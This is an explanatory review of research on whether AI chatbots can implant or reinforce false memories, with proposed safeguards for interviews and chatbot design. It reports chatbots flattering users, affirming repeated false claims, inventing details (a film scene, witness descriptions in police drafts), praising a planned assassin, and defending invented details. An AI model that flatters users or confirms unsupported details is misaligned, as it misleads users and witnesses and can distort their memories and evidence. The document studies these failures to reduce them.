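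These experiments also did not single out heavy users of companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. The robbery experiment's measure of chatbot experience is a poor substitute, because it doesn't separate someone who asks for spreadsheet formulas from someone who confides in a chatbot every night. Going by the regression, both should have fewer false memories than a beginner. But the one who confides has far more conversations about their own past, and may be much more willing to accept what the chatbot says about it.

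## What is known about chatbots in ordinary use

In the experiments that found false memories, researchers had decided what the AI would get wrong. An ordinary chatbot can give a user a false memory only if it produces or approves a false detail without being instructed to, the user accepts the detail, and the user later remembers it as part of what happened. There is a fair amount of evidence on how often models produce or approve falsehoods, including the errors that Sim and colleagues counted in AI summaries of a car accident, but very little on what users remember afterwards.

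### Repeating a false claim fifty times

Most models rarely affirm a plainly false statement, even when a user keeps repeating it. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that GPT-3.5 affirmed the claims most often, in 12.3 percent of its replies (about 615 of 5,000). The rate was 3.1 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, below 1.5 percent for four other models, and 0.08 percent (four replies) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

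GPT-3.5's answers changed over a conversation, which the averages don't show. It affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time it was asked and 18 the fiftieth time. It alternated between agreeing and disagreeing with some statements, so a persistent user could get either answer depending on when they stopped asking.

These percentages do not measure how often chatbots mislead people, because few users say the same thing 50 times and the researchers also counted as affirmations replies that rejected the claim but contained another serious falsehood. All seven models are old as of December 2026. The result for obscure statements is probably the most important for memory. These statements accounted for 18 percent of the prompts and 23.4 percent of the affirmations, so models affirmed them about 1.4 times as often as the other statements. A user's tenth birthday party is more obscure than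 anything on the list, because a model has no information about it except what the user provides.

People with a false memory usually ask a question that takes it for granted rather than stating it as a claim. QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026) reports that the researcher KhudaBukhsh asked ChatGPT about the scene in *Good Will Hunting* with the Hitler reference. There is no such scene, but ChatGPT made one up. The user here plays the role of the researcher in Loftus's studies, asking the misleading question, and the chatbot fills in the details. A user who had sincerely misremembered the film would have come away with new details to support the mistake.

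*Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading models and found that the framing of a prompt changed how strongly the models corrected misinformation.

In long conversations, a chatbot may also misreport what the user said earlier. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a coding session in which the user postponed work on a software framework and promised to return to it. The model replied with warm agreement, then listed the promise among the things to avoid. Bensen later showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. The evidence is thin, since both main examples come from Bensen's own sessions and Bensen alone judged the models' answers. But in a conversation about the past, such an error would be hard to catch because it would look like the user's own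 account.

### Playing along with invented memories

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question of memory. It tested assistants that store facts about the user, as many chatbots now do. The researchers wrote 1,700 test questions based on simulated long-running conversations, and 200 of these referred to a plausible but false version of something in the user's past. Another language model scored how well each reply resisted the false version. The table compares these scores with scores for resisting ordinary factual errors. A score of 100 means complete resistance.

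| Model | False facts, no store | Invented memories, no store | Invented memories, with a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

Three of the four models were much better at correcting a false fact than at questioning a false memory, and GPT-4o-mini was modestly better. Without a memory store, the models had no information about the user and could have said so, but three of the four mostly went along with the invented memory.

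A store made things worse, which is surprising because it should have let the assistant check the user's version. Hu and colleagues found that models gave retrieved entries more than twice as much weight as the user's question, and that the stores often returned entries with little connection to the question. An entry that resembles the false memory may seem to support it.

The scores are averages of graded judgements, so a score of 22 does not mean that the assistant affirmed 78 percent of the memories. The test also counts any memory missing from the store as invented. Real users have long pasts they have never mentioned to a chatbot, so an assistant that challenged every unrecorded memory would do well on OP-Bench but usually be wrong about real users.

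No people took part, so the test provides no direct evidence about human memory. It measures something like the confirmatory feedback in the interview experiments, because the assistant approves a mistaken detail that the user already has.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

If a chatbot's stored memories are inaccurate, it could repeat the errors to the user months later. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, using ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested from OpenAI and donated. The histories of 65 of these people contained 2,050 stored memories, 96 percent of which ChatGPT had saved without an explicit request.

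The researchers used GPT-4o to classify how well each entry followed from what the user had typed. It put 77 percent down as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, a reasonable guess but not something the user said. There was roughly one unsupported entry per person. Some of these may be accurate, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

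The paper's headline figure is that 84 percent of entries are directly grounded in what users said. That figure comes from a looser measure, how much an entry's words overlap with the user's, so an entry can count as grounded even if it gets the user's meaning wrong.

The audit compares ChatGPT's saved entries with what users typed, not with what happened to them. If a user misremembers an argument and ChatGPT accurately records that account, the entry counts as faithful. When the chatbot mentions the argument months later, the user may have forgotten telling it the story and take the mention as independent support. Dash and colleagues did not examine whether users read their entries or whether the entries changed what users remembered.

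### Witness statements drafted by AI

Some of the best evidence of a deployed system inventing details about a person's past comes from the police. *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists writing witness statements as a possible use of language models in British policing. Hertfordshire Constabulary had already tried this in domestic abuse cases with a tool called ADA. An officer interviewed the victim by video call, and ADA transcribed the audio and drafted a statement a few minutes after the interview ended. The officer then corrected the draft, and the victim read and signed it.

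Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, found that drafts in the trial's error log contained several invented details of the kind lawyers ask about in court. One draft included the sentence "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness had given no description. Another added that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view. A third gave the time of a threat as about 18:00, although nobody had mentioned a time.

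The evaluators found subtler differences between an ADA draft and an officer's statement from the same interview. The officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand as she called for help, whereas in the ADA draft he took the phone and disconnected the call.

The log shows that such errors happen but not how often, because it doesn't record how many statements were free of them. The trial used the first version of the software, and inventions became easier to prevent as the trial went on. The evaluators did not interview any witnesses.

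Officers who had used ADA trusted the checking process because both the officer and the witness read the statement before it became final. But checking also puts the witness's memory at risk, because a shaken witness reads a fluent first-person account that may contain errors. The original experience is still fresh at that point, which should help the witness notice them. If a false detail gets through, the witness may read it again before a trial many months later, when much of the original memory has gone. The officer may also miss an added detail, since spotting one depends partly on the interviewer's memory, as Walley and Glasspoole-Bird point out.

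An invented detail can do damage even if the witness's memory is unaffected. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) explain that the detail could make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. In a strong case, the defence could find it and use it to discredit the witness. Correcting the draft doesn't fully solve this, because the police should list the original version among their unused material, and the defence could argue that the witness had changed their story.

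Calder and colleagues also describe how, in 2025, the authorities banned supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly on the basis of police intelligence that referred to an earlier match against West Ham. Microsoft's Copilot had made up that earlier match. This was an error in a document, and nothing suggests that anyone remembered attending the invented match.

Two forensic psychologists, Milne and Brandon May, have begun to test how AI affects witnesses' memories. In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* (Milne, 2026), they say their ongoing research has found less accurate recall and more errors after contact with sycophantic AI that approves and elaborates people's accounts. One would expect this from the work on confirmatory feedback. The article gives no figures or details of the method, so readers cannot yet tell how large the effect is or whether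 ordinary chatbots would produce it.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some people use a chatbot to imitate someone who has died, by giving it the person's messages, habits and life story. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who had done this for at least a month, mostly to imitate a parent or grandparent.

One woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot playing her grandmother. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that her grandmother had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman began to wonder whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up.

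The exchange resembles the lost-in-the-mall procedure in that an apparent relative told her a plausible childhood story alongside true details. The relative was also the person she missed, and the only one who could have confirmed whether the episode happened. But she did not report a false memory. She said she had no memory of the scarf, and she correctly identified the chatbot as a possible source. If the episode never happened, and she later came to picture it and forgot her doubts, that would be a false memory. A single interview can't show whether she did.

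Li and Lan say that AI-generated "new memories" blur with real ones. Some of these are memories of real conversations with a chatbot. One man, for example, used a chatbot that imitated his late grandfather and showed it new photographs of their village. Remembering that conversation is not an error unless he comes to believe that he had it with his grandfather.

Among other users, one woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want the chatbot to be like that, and another said that talking to her imitation grandmother had made vague memories stronger. Neither account shows that a memory was false. A chatbot can make a memory more vivid by reminding the user of real details, by adding invented ones, or both.

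### Osler's argument about hallucinating with AI

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that it is misleading to think of a chatbot as simply giving a user false information. *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper in February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. Osler starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain to tools and other people. In the theory's best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease named Otto writes a museum's address in a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what the brain does for other people.

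Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that recalls earlier conversations. When Otto asks for his favourite places in New York, the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist. The chatbot might also show him a generated picture of himself there. If Otto's memory includes the chatbot, the error has become part of his remembering, not just something that reached him from outside, and in that sense he hallucinates *with* the AI.

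The other half of the argument concerns errors that begin with the user. People often check their sense of reality against someone else's, such as by asking whether a partner can hear the same ringing noise. A chatbot can seem to offer this kind of confirmation, but it usually builds on whatever the user has said. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to get a fortune that one's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude offered advice without questioning whether the fortune existed. Osler expects better fact-checking to be of limited help, because a chatbot cannot look up what happened in someone's family.

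Osler's only worked example of a false memory, however, is imaginary, and the real cases are about belief. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed and knew he was "very well trained". Doctors judged that he had psychosis. His belief implied that he had trained as an assassin, but none of the messages Osler quotes shows him remembering any training. Another man, Eugene Torres, came to believe after long conversations with ChatGPT that he was trapped in a simulated world. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis*, an interview with Osler, adds the case of a woman who believed that ChatGPT could bring back her dead brother.

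There is good independent evidence that chatbots can change beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed this in experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. However, believing a conspiracy theory is very different from remembering an event from one's own life.

The theory also counts more things as false memories than the usual definition does. If the chatbot is part of Otto's memory, every wrong entry it stores distorts his remembering, even if he has never seen the entry. The experiments in this field test what a person remembers without help. By that standard, Otto has a false memory only if he still recalls visiting the museum when the chatbot is switched off. Osler suggests that a generated picture could produce such a recollection. Experiments with edited photographs make this plausible, but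 it is a prediction about Otto, not a report of a case.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chail | Court record with his messages | A belief about himself, which the chatbot encouraged |
| Torres | Press report | A belief about reality |
| The woman with the dead brother | Magazine interview with Osler | A belief about what ChatGPT could do |
| The scarf | Research interview | Doubt about whether an event took place |
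| ADA's added description | Error log from a police trial | A draft statement |

The court record confirms what Sarai wrote to Chail, but not that he would have acted differently without those messages. The error log confirms that ADA added a description. None of the five shows that anyone formed a false memory.

They also don't include anyone who recovered a supposed memory of abuse or another hidden event while talking to a chatbot. Psychologists would fear this case most after the memory wars, and therapy or companion chats are the obvious place for it to happen. A user might ask why they find it hard to trust people, and the chatbot might suggest a childhood event that would explain it. Verifying such a case would require the full conversation, evidence of what the person remembered beforehand, their own description of the new memory, and an independent record of what happened. A screenshot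 or social media post would supply at most part of the conversation.

### Why logs and case reports can't give a rate

An independent record of what happened is usually missing. Suppose a company searches its chat logs and finds 1,000 users who recalled a new detail of their childhood after the chatbot asked about it. Questions often help people remember real things, so some of these details may be true. The logs would look the same whether 100 or 500 of them were false.

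Even if researchers knew which details were false, they would need a baseline to judge the effect of chatbots, because people also misremember their childhoods when talking to a sister or looking through a photo album.

Case reports cannot show how often chatbot users form false memories, or how common such memories are without chatbots. The reports come from people who noticed that something was wrong, or whose families did. A person with a convincing false memory has no reason to report it, so many cases could go unseen. However, dramatic cases attract disproportionate attention, and some of the memories that people blame on a chatbot may be true or may have come from elsewhere. The number of reports could therefore be far too low or far too high.

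Logs can still show influence. If a user first says they don't remember who was at a party, the chatbot mentions an uncle, and the user later describes what the uncle was wearing, the conversation has probably affected the account. A dated photograph of the party might show whether the uncle was there. Without one, even a complete recording of the conversation may not establish whether the account is accurate. The audio of the Hertfordshire interview proves that the witness never described the woman in the draft, but the woman may well have been of average height with brown hair.

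## Safeguards for users, interviews and chatbot design

Of all the safeguards against suggestion, warnings have the most evidence behind them. Psychologists have tested them for over forty years, mostly by telling people just before the memory test that something they read or heard earlier may be wrong. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers on these late warnings. These are the averages from experiments that compared warned and unwarned people directly:

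| | No warning (%) | Warning just before the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misled people who accepted the false detail | 42.3 | 28.5 |
| Other people who accepted it (the baseline) | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Difference (points) | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| Misled people who remembered the true detail | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Other people who remembered it | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Difference (points) | 23.2 | 8.1 |

By either measure, a warning removed nearly two-thirds of the misinformation effect. People who had not been misled were slightly less accurate about the true details after a warning, but that drop of 3.3 points could be due to chance.

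The paper's better-known figure is that warnings cut the effect to 43 percent of its size, which makes them look weaker than they are. It comes from dividing two odds ratios:

1.47 / 3.40 ≈ 0.43

An odds ratio of 1 means that the false information had no effect, so even a perfect warning would leave 1 / 3.40, or 29 percent, on this measure.

In three of the studies, the researchers explained before the test that they had planted false details and why. No reliable misinformation effect remained after this explanation, although the explanation's advantage over ordinary warnings fell just short of significance in a stricter analysis. Warnings that discredited the source, for example by pointing out that the account came from the driver who caused the accident, worked no better than other warnings.

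Many of these warnings would be impossible outside a laboratory because they stated that false details were definitely present, which a police officer usually doesn't know. Warnings that only mentioned the possibility were not reliably less effective, but there were too few studies to rule out a difference.

A recent experiment offers weaker support for such general warnings. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) showed 309 people four videos of similar surveillance missions, then gave them a false account of the first one. A general warning reduced errors when people had to recognise details, but not when they had to recall them, either freely or in answer to questions. Similar missions are easy to mix up even without a false account, and users who tell a chatbot about one of many similar meetings or family arguments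 may have the same difficulty.

### Why a label can fail where a specific warning works

Telling people that an AI wrote a summary did not detectably protect their memory of a car accident. Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) suggest why in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*. They showed 48 students 15 photographs of a staged murder scene, each followed by a description with one false detail, such as a bungalow where the photograph showed a two-storey house. Before the test, every student read that the descriptions contained errors. For half of them, the researchers also printed the questions about falsely described details in red and the other questions in green.

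Students who had only the general warning did clearly worse on the falsely described details than on the others, while students who saw the colours showed no detectable difference. Much of the problem remained despite the general warning, but the warning may still have helped, since the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

Higham and colleagues think people normally search their memory for one answer and accept the first that seems familiar. A useful warning makes them look for two competing details and ask where each came from. With a general warning, they do this only for questions where they already suspect a conflict. The students noticed just 38 percent of the false details. When those given the general warning missed a false detail, they chose the false answer more often than the true one. They were also more confident in wrong answers about falsely described details than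 in their other wrong answers.

The students had only two answers to choose from, so those who saw red could have improved by rejecting whichever seemed more familiar. Higham and colleagues therefore had another 44 students write their own answers, and the colours again removed the effect. Both samples were small, but the explanation fits the failure of the AI label, which didn't point to any particular detail to doubt.

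Software can track which details the user typed and which the chatbot added, and could mark the chatbot's additions in any summary of the conversation. Users would then know which details to check. The marks would not show which additions are false, because a chatbot can't identify its own false statements.

### Warnings in advance and lessons about memory

A warning given before the false information can work even better, because people can catch a false detail when they encounter it. Blank and Launay describe a 1982 experiment in which Loftus and two colleagues told participants that the police cadet who wrote a report was inexperienced. This reduced errors only if participants heard it before reading the report. Advance warnings can also protect people who answer questions about the same event more than once, according to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation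 Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020).

Blank and Launay left advance warnings out of their analysis, partly because nobody can predict when a witness will come across a false account. But a company that runs a chatbot knows when a user is about to talk to it, and could display a warning whenever a conversation turns to the user's past. This should work better than a permanent notice, which users may learn to ignore.

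Another option is to teach people how memory goes wrong without saying that any particular source is unreliable. Spearing, Mah and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, tried this with 422 people who had received false details about a mock crime. In one experiment, people who received the instructions before the test answered 64 percent of the questions about those details correctly, compared with 59 percent for people who did not. In a second, the figures were 62 and 56 percent. This gain is about half of what ordinary warnings achieve, but an interviewer can use the instructions without knowing whether the witness has heard anything false. The instructions also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, which matters in court.

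Direct warnings may still help when witnesses have talked to each other. In *Protecting against misinformation*, pairs of people saw different versions of a crime and then influenced each other's answers. An extended warning removed this influence from their later memory tests, while two other methods only reduced it.

### Writing down one's own account first

People who want to discuss an important event with a chatbot can write down what they remember before they start. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues developed a booklet, the Self-Administered Interview, that guides witnesses through their own recall soon after an event. In their experiments, published in 2012, witnesses who had completed it were less affected by misleading information later. An early interview with Dando and Adam's neutral chatbot also helped people recall more a week later.

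But an early test can make memory worse. Higham and colleagues describe experiments by Jason Chan and Jessica LaPaglia in which people answered questions about an event before they received false details. They later remembered the original details less well than people who had not taken the early test. Chan and LaPaglia think that recalling a memory makes it easier to rewrite for a short time, though other psychologists dispute this. The early questions may also have drawn people's attention to the same details in the false account, so they learned the false versions better. Researchers have reduced the problem by warning people soon after the false account, but a warning a day later did not help.

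A full account in one's own words probably protects better than a short quiz. A written record of either, made before a conversation with a chatbot, also lets the user or an investigator check whether the account changed afterward. The record may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't have caused them.

### Reversing an implanted memory

Correcting a memory of a whole invented event is harder than correcting a detail, because there is often no original memory to return to. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) suggested two false childhood events to students alongside two true ones. By the third interview, the students had developed false memories in 27 percent of cases with mild suggestion and 56 percent with heavy suggestion.

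The researchers then reminded the students that a memory can come from a family story or a photograph rather than from experience. A new interviewer also explained that repeated questioning can create false memories. The false memory rates fell to about 15 and 25 percent, close to their levels after the first interview, and memories of the true events were much less affected. The change of interviewer may itself have helped, because the students had no wish to please the new one.

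Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report in *Unringing the bell* that about 60 percent of the heavy-suggestion group still believed the events had happened. A year later, after a full explanation of the experiment, false memories had fallen to 5 percent, but about a quarter of participants still believed in or remembered an event.

Greene and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they followed up the Irish participants who had been told they were once lost in a mall. Before the interviewers revealed that the researchers had invented the story, 52 percent of participants believed it without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, only 7 percent said they believed it. The share who said they remembered the event fell more slowly, from 14 percent to 11 percent immediately afterwards and 6 percent three days later. Most of those who still remembered it no longer believed it had happened.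 The psychologist Jean Piaget had a memory like this, of a kidnapping attempt that his nanny later admitted she had made up.

The two results are compatible if each method affects a different judgement. People who are told that an event is false have a reason to stop believing in it, but they can still have a mental picture of it. A reminder about family stories gives them a reason to doubt where that picture came from, although the event may still seem likely.

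Companies that discover a chatbot has given false information could therefore tell users plainly what was wrong and explain how the error may have entered their memory. The explanation may also make people more careful in general. In *Debriefing works*, false memories of invented news stories fell from 12 percent to about 7 percent after the researchers revealed the deception, and the rate was also lower for invented stories participants had not seen before.

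### When the suggestion seems to come from the user

One well-designed experiment found no benefit from training people to tell apart the sources of their memories. In Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues' *Trained but still tricked* (2025), 294 people marked which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers listed five events that each participant had supposedly confirmed, including one they had denied, such as losing their swimming trunks at a pool. Half of the participants later received the training.

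| At the final session | With training (%) | Without training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False belief that the event happened | 20.4 | 22.3 |
| False memory of the event | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The false-memory figures represent only seven people and four people, too few to show whether the training had any effect. But it didn't produce the large drop that Oeberst and colleagues saw. Bücken and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too easy or had too many steps. They also point out that the false suggestion seemed to come from the participants themselves, so participants had no outside source to suspect.

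A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can wrongly attribute a statement to the user. Someone who reads "you told me last month that your brother was there" has less reason to be suspicious than someone who reads "your brother was probably there". A safer design would show the user's original message, with its date, whenever the chatbot refers to it. If there is no such message, the chatbot shouldn't claim there is.

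### Discrediting AI in advance

Companies commonly warn users with a short disclaimer. In 2025, Spearing and colleagues tested one that ChatGPT used: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They placed it after a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The disclaimer made no detectable difference to how much the article influenced readers.

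They also tried discrediting AI before people read the misleading article, using a passage that explained that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent evidence. Readers came to trust AI less, but the article still influenced them. A correction afterwards, which said that the article's evidence was largely wrong and described criticisms of the theory, reduced the article's influence. Readers who received both the passage and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the article.

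Corrections and advance discrediting did not differ significantly in their effects (p = 0.41), and the discrediting passage on its own came close to having a significant effect (p = 0.07), so it doesn't follow that only corrections work. The better-supported conclusion is that people need a reason to doubt the particular claim as well as the source.

These experiments measured changes in readers' reasoning and beliefs rather than their memory. Readers rated claims such as that lower taxes for companies would benefit society. A disclaimer could still affect whether people remember a false detail as something they saw, but these results are no reason to rely on one.

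### Questions that don't supply the answer

Warnings and corrections try to limit the damage from a suggestion. Good interviewing avoids making it. Experiments with human interviewers support four basic rules:

- Begin with free recall, so that the witness gives a full account before any question can add to it.
- Ask open questions, such as "What was he wearing?", and use only details the witness has already mentioned.
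- Accept "I don't know". People whom Ackil and Zaragoza forced to guess later remembered some of their guesses as real.
- Give no feedback on whether an answer is right. Approval makes false memories more common and witnesses more confident.

*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* notes that the supreme courts of New Jersey and Oregon relied on research on feedback to witnesses in 2011 and 2012 when they reconsidered how far to trust witnesses' reports of their own certainty. An interviewer who follows the rule about feedback can still be friendly, for example by thanking a witness for their time or acknowledging that the event was upsetting, because neither remark implies that a detail is true or false.

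Chatbots can follow these rules. Dando and Adam's chatbot asked plain questions, and a week later the people it had interviewed were about 89 percent accurate, similar to those a person had interviewed early. An earlier chatbot used the cognitive interview, a police technique in which witnesses mentally return to the scene and describe everything freely. Rashid Minhas, Camilla Elphick and Julia Shaw tested it in 2022 on people who had watched a video of sexual harassment. It collected more accurate information than a free-recall form, a questionnaire or a simpler chatbot did.

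A well-built chatbot could be less suggestive than a person. Human interviewers depart from the script, as Buchanan found with children, and may nod at an answer they hoped for. A chatbot with fixed questions does neither and keeps a complete record of what it asked. Its developers can test the questions on volunteers before any witness sees them, and can correct a bad question in every interview from then on.

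This case is strongest for chatbots that don't write their own questions. Questions that an LLM wrote for children led to more errors about central details, and Zhou and colleagues' small study found no gain in accuracy from telling a model to follow an interview protocol. In a criminal investigation, the safest use of an LLM would be to choose the next question from an expert-approved list. This would make the interview less flexible, but the model couldn't introduce a detail, such as a tattoo, that the approved questions don't mention.

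### One misleading exchange, rewritten

The robbery experiment included an exchange about a security camera and a getaway car that didn't exist. The table goes through it line by line to show how it could be repaired.

| What the police chatbot did | Neutral replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about a camera while taking the car for granted | "What, if anything, do you remember about the area outside the store?" | Mentions neither a camera nor a car |
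| Said that the answer was correct | "Thank you, I've noted that." | Acknowledges the answer without judging it |
| Repeated the car in its reply | "You mentioned a camera. What do you remember about it?" | Uses only what the witness said, and only if they said it |
| Added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and the robbers' faces | No replacement | The witness doesn't need a theory about the evidence |
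| Explained how this could help to catch the robbers | No replacement | Makes the detail seem important, which may discourage doubt |
| Praised the witness's attention to detail | "It's fine to say that you don't know or aren't sure." | Encourages accuracy instead of rewarding an answer |

The neutral version is shorter and less flattering, and some users may find it cold. Witnesses might also fail to mention a camera that a direct question would have brought to mind. The interviewer can ask about cameras after the witness has finished the free account, and should record that the answer followed a direct question.

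Ordinary chatbots need a slightly different rule, because users often ask them to confirm something. Suppose a user mentions a family quarrel that followed a birthday party years ago and asks whether an uncle was at the party. A chatbot with no record of the party should say so, repeat what the user has said about it, and perhaps suggest looking for a dated photograph. It can still be sympathetic about the quarrel. If the user wants help imagining how the day might have gone, the chatbot should label the result as invention, though the implantation experiments suggest that imagining an event carries some risk even when it is labeled.

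### An evaluation over many turns

Developers could test whether a model behaves this way by running it through long simulated conversations. Each simulated user would have a past that the researchers had written in advance. They would give the model records of some events, leave others undocumented, and have the user misremember a few. The test would then count three kinds of error:

presupposition rate = questions that assume an unsupported detail / all questions

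unsupported confirmation rate = unsupported details the model approves / unsupported details the user offers

reversal rate = changes of position without new evidence / times the user expresses doubt

A detail is "unsupported" if neither the user nor the records have supplied it. A confirmation is also unsupported if the detail came only from the user. A false claim about what the user said earlier would count as a presupposition even if it were phrased as a statement.

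Reversals need careful scoring because a model is sometimes right to change its position. If a dated message shows that the party was on Saturday, the model shouldn't switch to Sunday just because the user sounds unsure. But if the model invented the uncle, it should withdraw that detail as soon as the user questions it. Defending an invented detail, as the police chatbot did when a witness doubted the tattoo, would therefore need a separate penalty.

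Long conversations matter because small error rates add up. If a model introduced an unsupported detail in 1 percent of its replies, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 100 replies would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The test should also count how often each false detail comes up, since repetition strengthens false memories. It should measure how much correct information the model obtains too, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss the past.

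Much of what is needed to test AI interviewers for leading questions already exists. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on simulated participants, each with 200 written memories and traits such as a poor memory or a reluctance to share private information. An LLM counts the interviewer's leading questions, including any that contain an assumption. Scores from these simulations were compared with scores from five AI interviewers' interviews of 450 real people, and the correlation averaged 0.86 across 12 measures. The interviews were about weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work, so the method would need to be validated again for witnesses.

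None of the measures assesses memory accuracy, which can't be measured in a simulation. The simulated participants answer from memories that the researchers' software generated before the interview. An interviewer might mislead them into a wrong answer, but that wouldn't show whether a person would remember the false detail a week later. One well-placed question might also do more harm than ten clumsy ones, yet the interviewer who asked the ten would score worse on the counts.

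Researchers would therefore also need to test a few models on people. Volunteers would watch a film, discuss it with a high-scoring or low-scoring model, and later take a memory test. A control group would watch the film and take the test without a conversation. If the models that score well on the simulation also cause fewer false memories, developers can use the simulation for routine checks. If they don't, a high score may reflect good interviewing technique, but it doesn't show that a model is safe.

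### Rules for police and AI companies

Existing standards for investigative interviews are consistent with this evidence. In England and Wales, *Achieving Best Evidence*, the official guidance for interviewing vulnerable witnesses, recommends letting the witness give a free account before asking open questions, and warns against leading questions. The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts published in 2021, promote interviews based on rapport and open questions instead of pressure. Both were written for human interviewers, but their recommendations also apply when a chatbot asks the questions.

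Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks that LLMs might do for British police within about five years, including writing questions for a witness and finding passages in different statements that corroborate each other. If police used AI for both in one case, the search might count a detail that the model had suggested to several witnesses as independent support. Calder and colleagues think existing guidance on AI in policing is too general to deal with such practical risks.

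Some American states have begun to regulate police reports written with AI. A California law passed in 2025 requires any report written wholly or partly by AI to carry a notice saying so and an officer's signature confirming that they have reviewed it. The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. A Utah law passed the same year requires a disclaimer and a similar certification.

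Keeping the draft is the most useful of these rules for questions about memory. A defence lawyer can compare it with the recording to see whether a detail came from the officer or the software. The source of details has been a problem in some AI-drafted witness statements. But keeping the draft doesn't undo its effect on the officer who read it. To give an account unaffected by the draft, officers would have to record their own before reading it. This would use up some of the time the software saves, so a police force might require it only for serious cases or for details the footage doesn't show.

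The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

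A system that deliberately convinced people they had committed a crime, leading them to confess, could plausibly meet these conditions. An ordinary chatbot that agrees with a mistaken childhood memory probably wouldn't, because nobody designed it to deceive, its agreement may not affect any decision the user makes, and the harm may be slight. The ban therefore covers the most extreme memory manipulation but not the accidental errors that seem far more likely in ordinary use. Reducing those errors depends mainly on how companies build and test their models.

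### Screening users or protecting everyone

The traits that researchers have studied predict false memories too weakly for companies to identify susceptible users and protect only them. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with susceptibility, which is typical of the stronger results, and a company flags the fifth of its users who score highest on it. If the trait and susceptibility both follow a bell curve, this would catch about 28 percent of the most susceptible fifth, compared with 20 percent if the company chose users at random. Even a correlation of 0.35, as strong as the best single predictor in the Beijing study, would catch only about 36 percent.

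People who passed the screening might also assume they were safe. The company would have to collect sensitive information, such as intelligence scores or signs of dissociation, from people who only wanted to chat.

Protecting everyone has only small drawbacks by comparison. Neutral questions don't harm people who would have resisted leading questions, and warnings have at most a small effect on true memories. The main drawback is commercial, because users may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

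Some groups need extra care, but the setting usually shows who they are without a test. A service for schools will have children among its users, and one for care homes will have people with dementia. For older witnesses, Wylie, Patihis and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults*, recommend the cognitive interview, questions about where a memory came from, and encouragement to think carefully before answering. A chatbot could use all of these with witnesses of any age.
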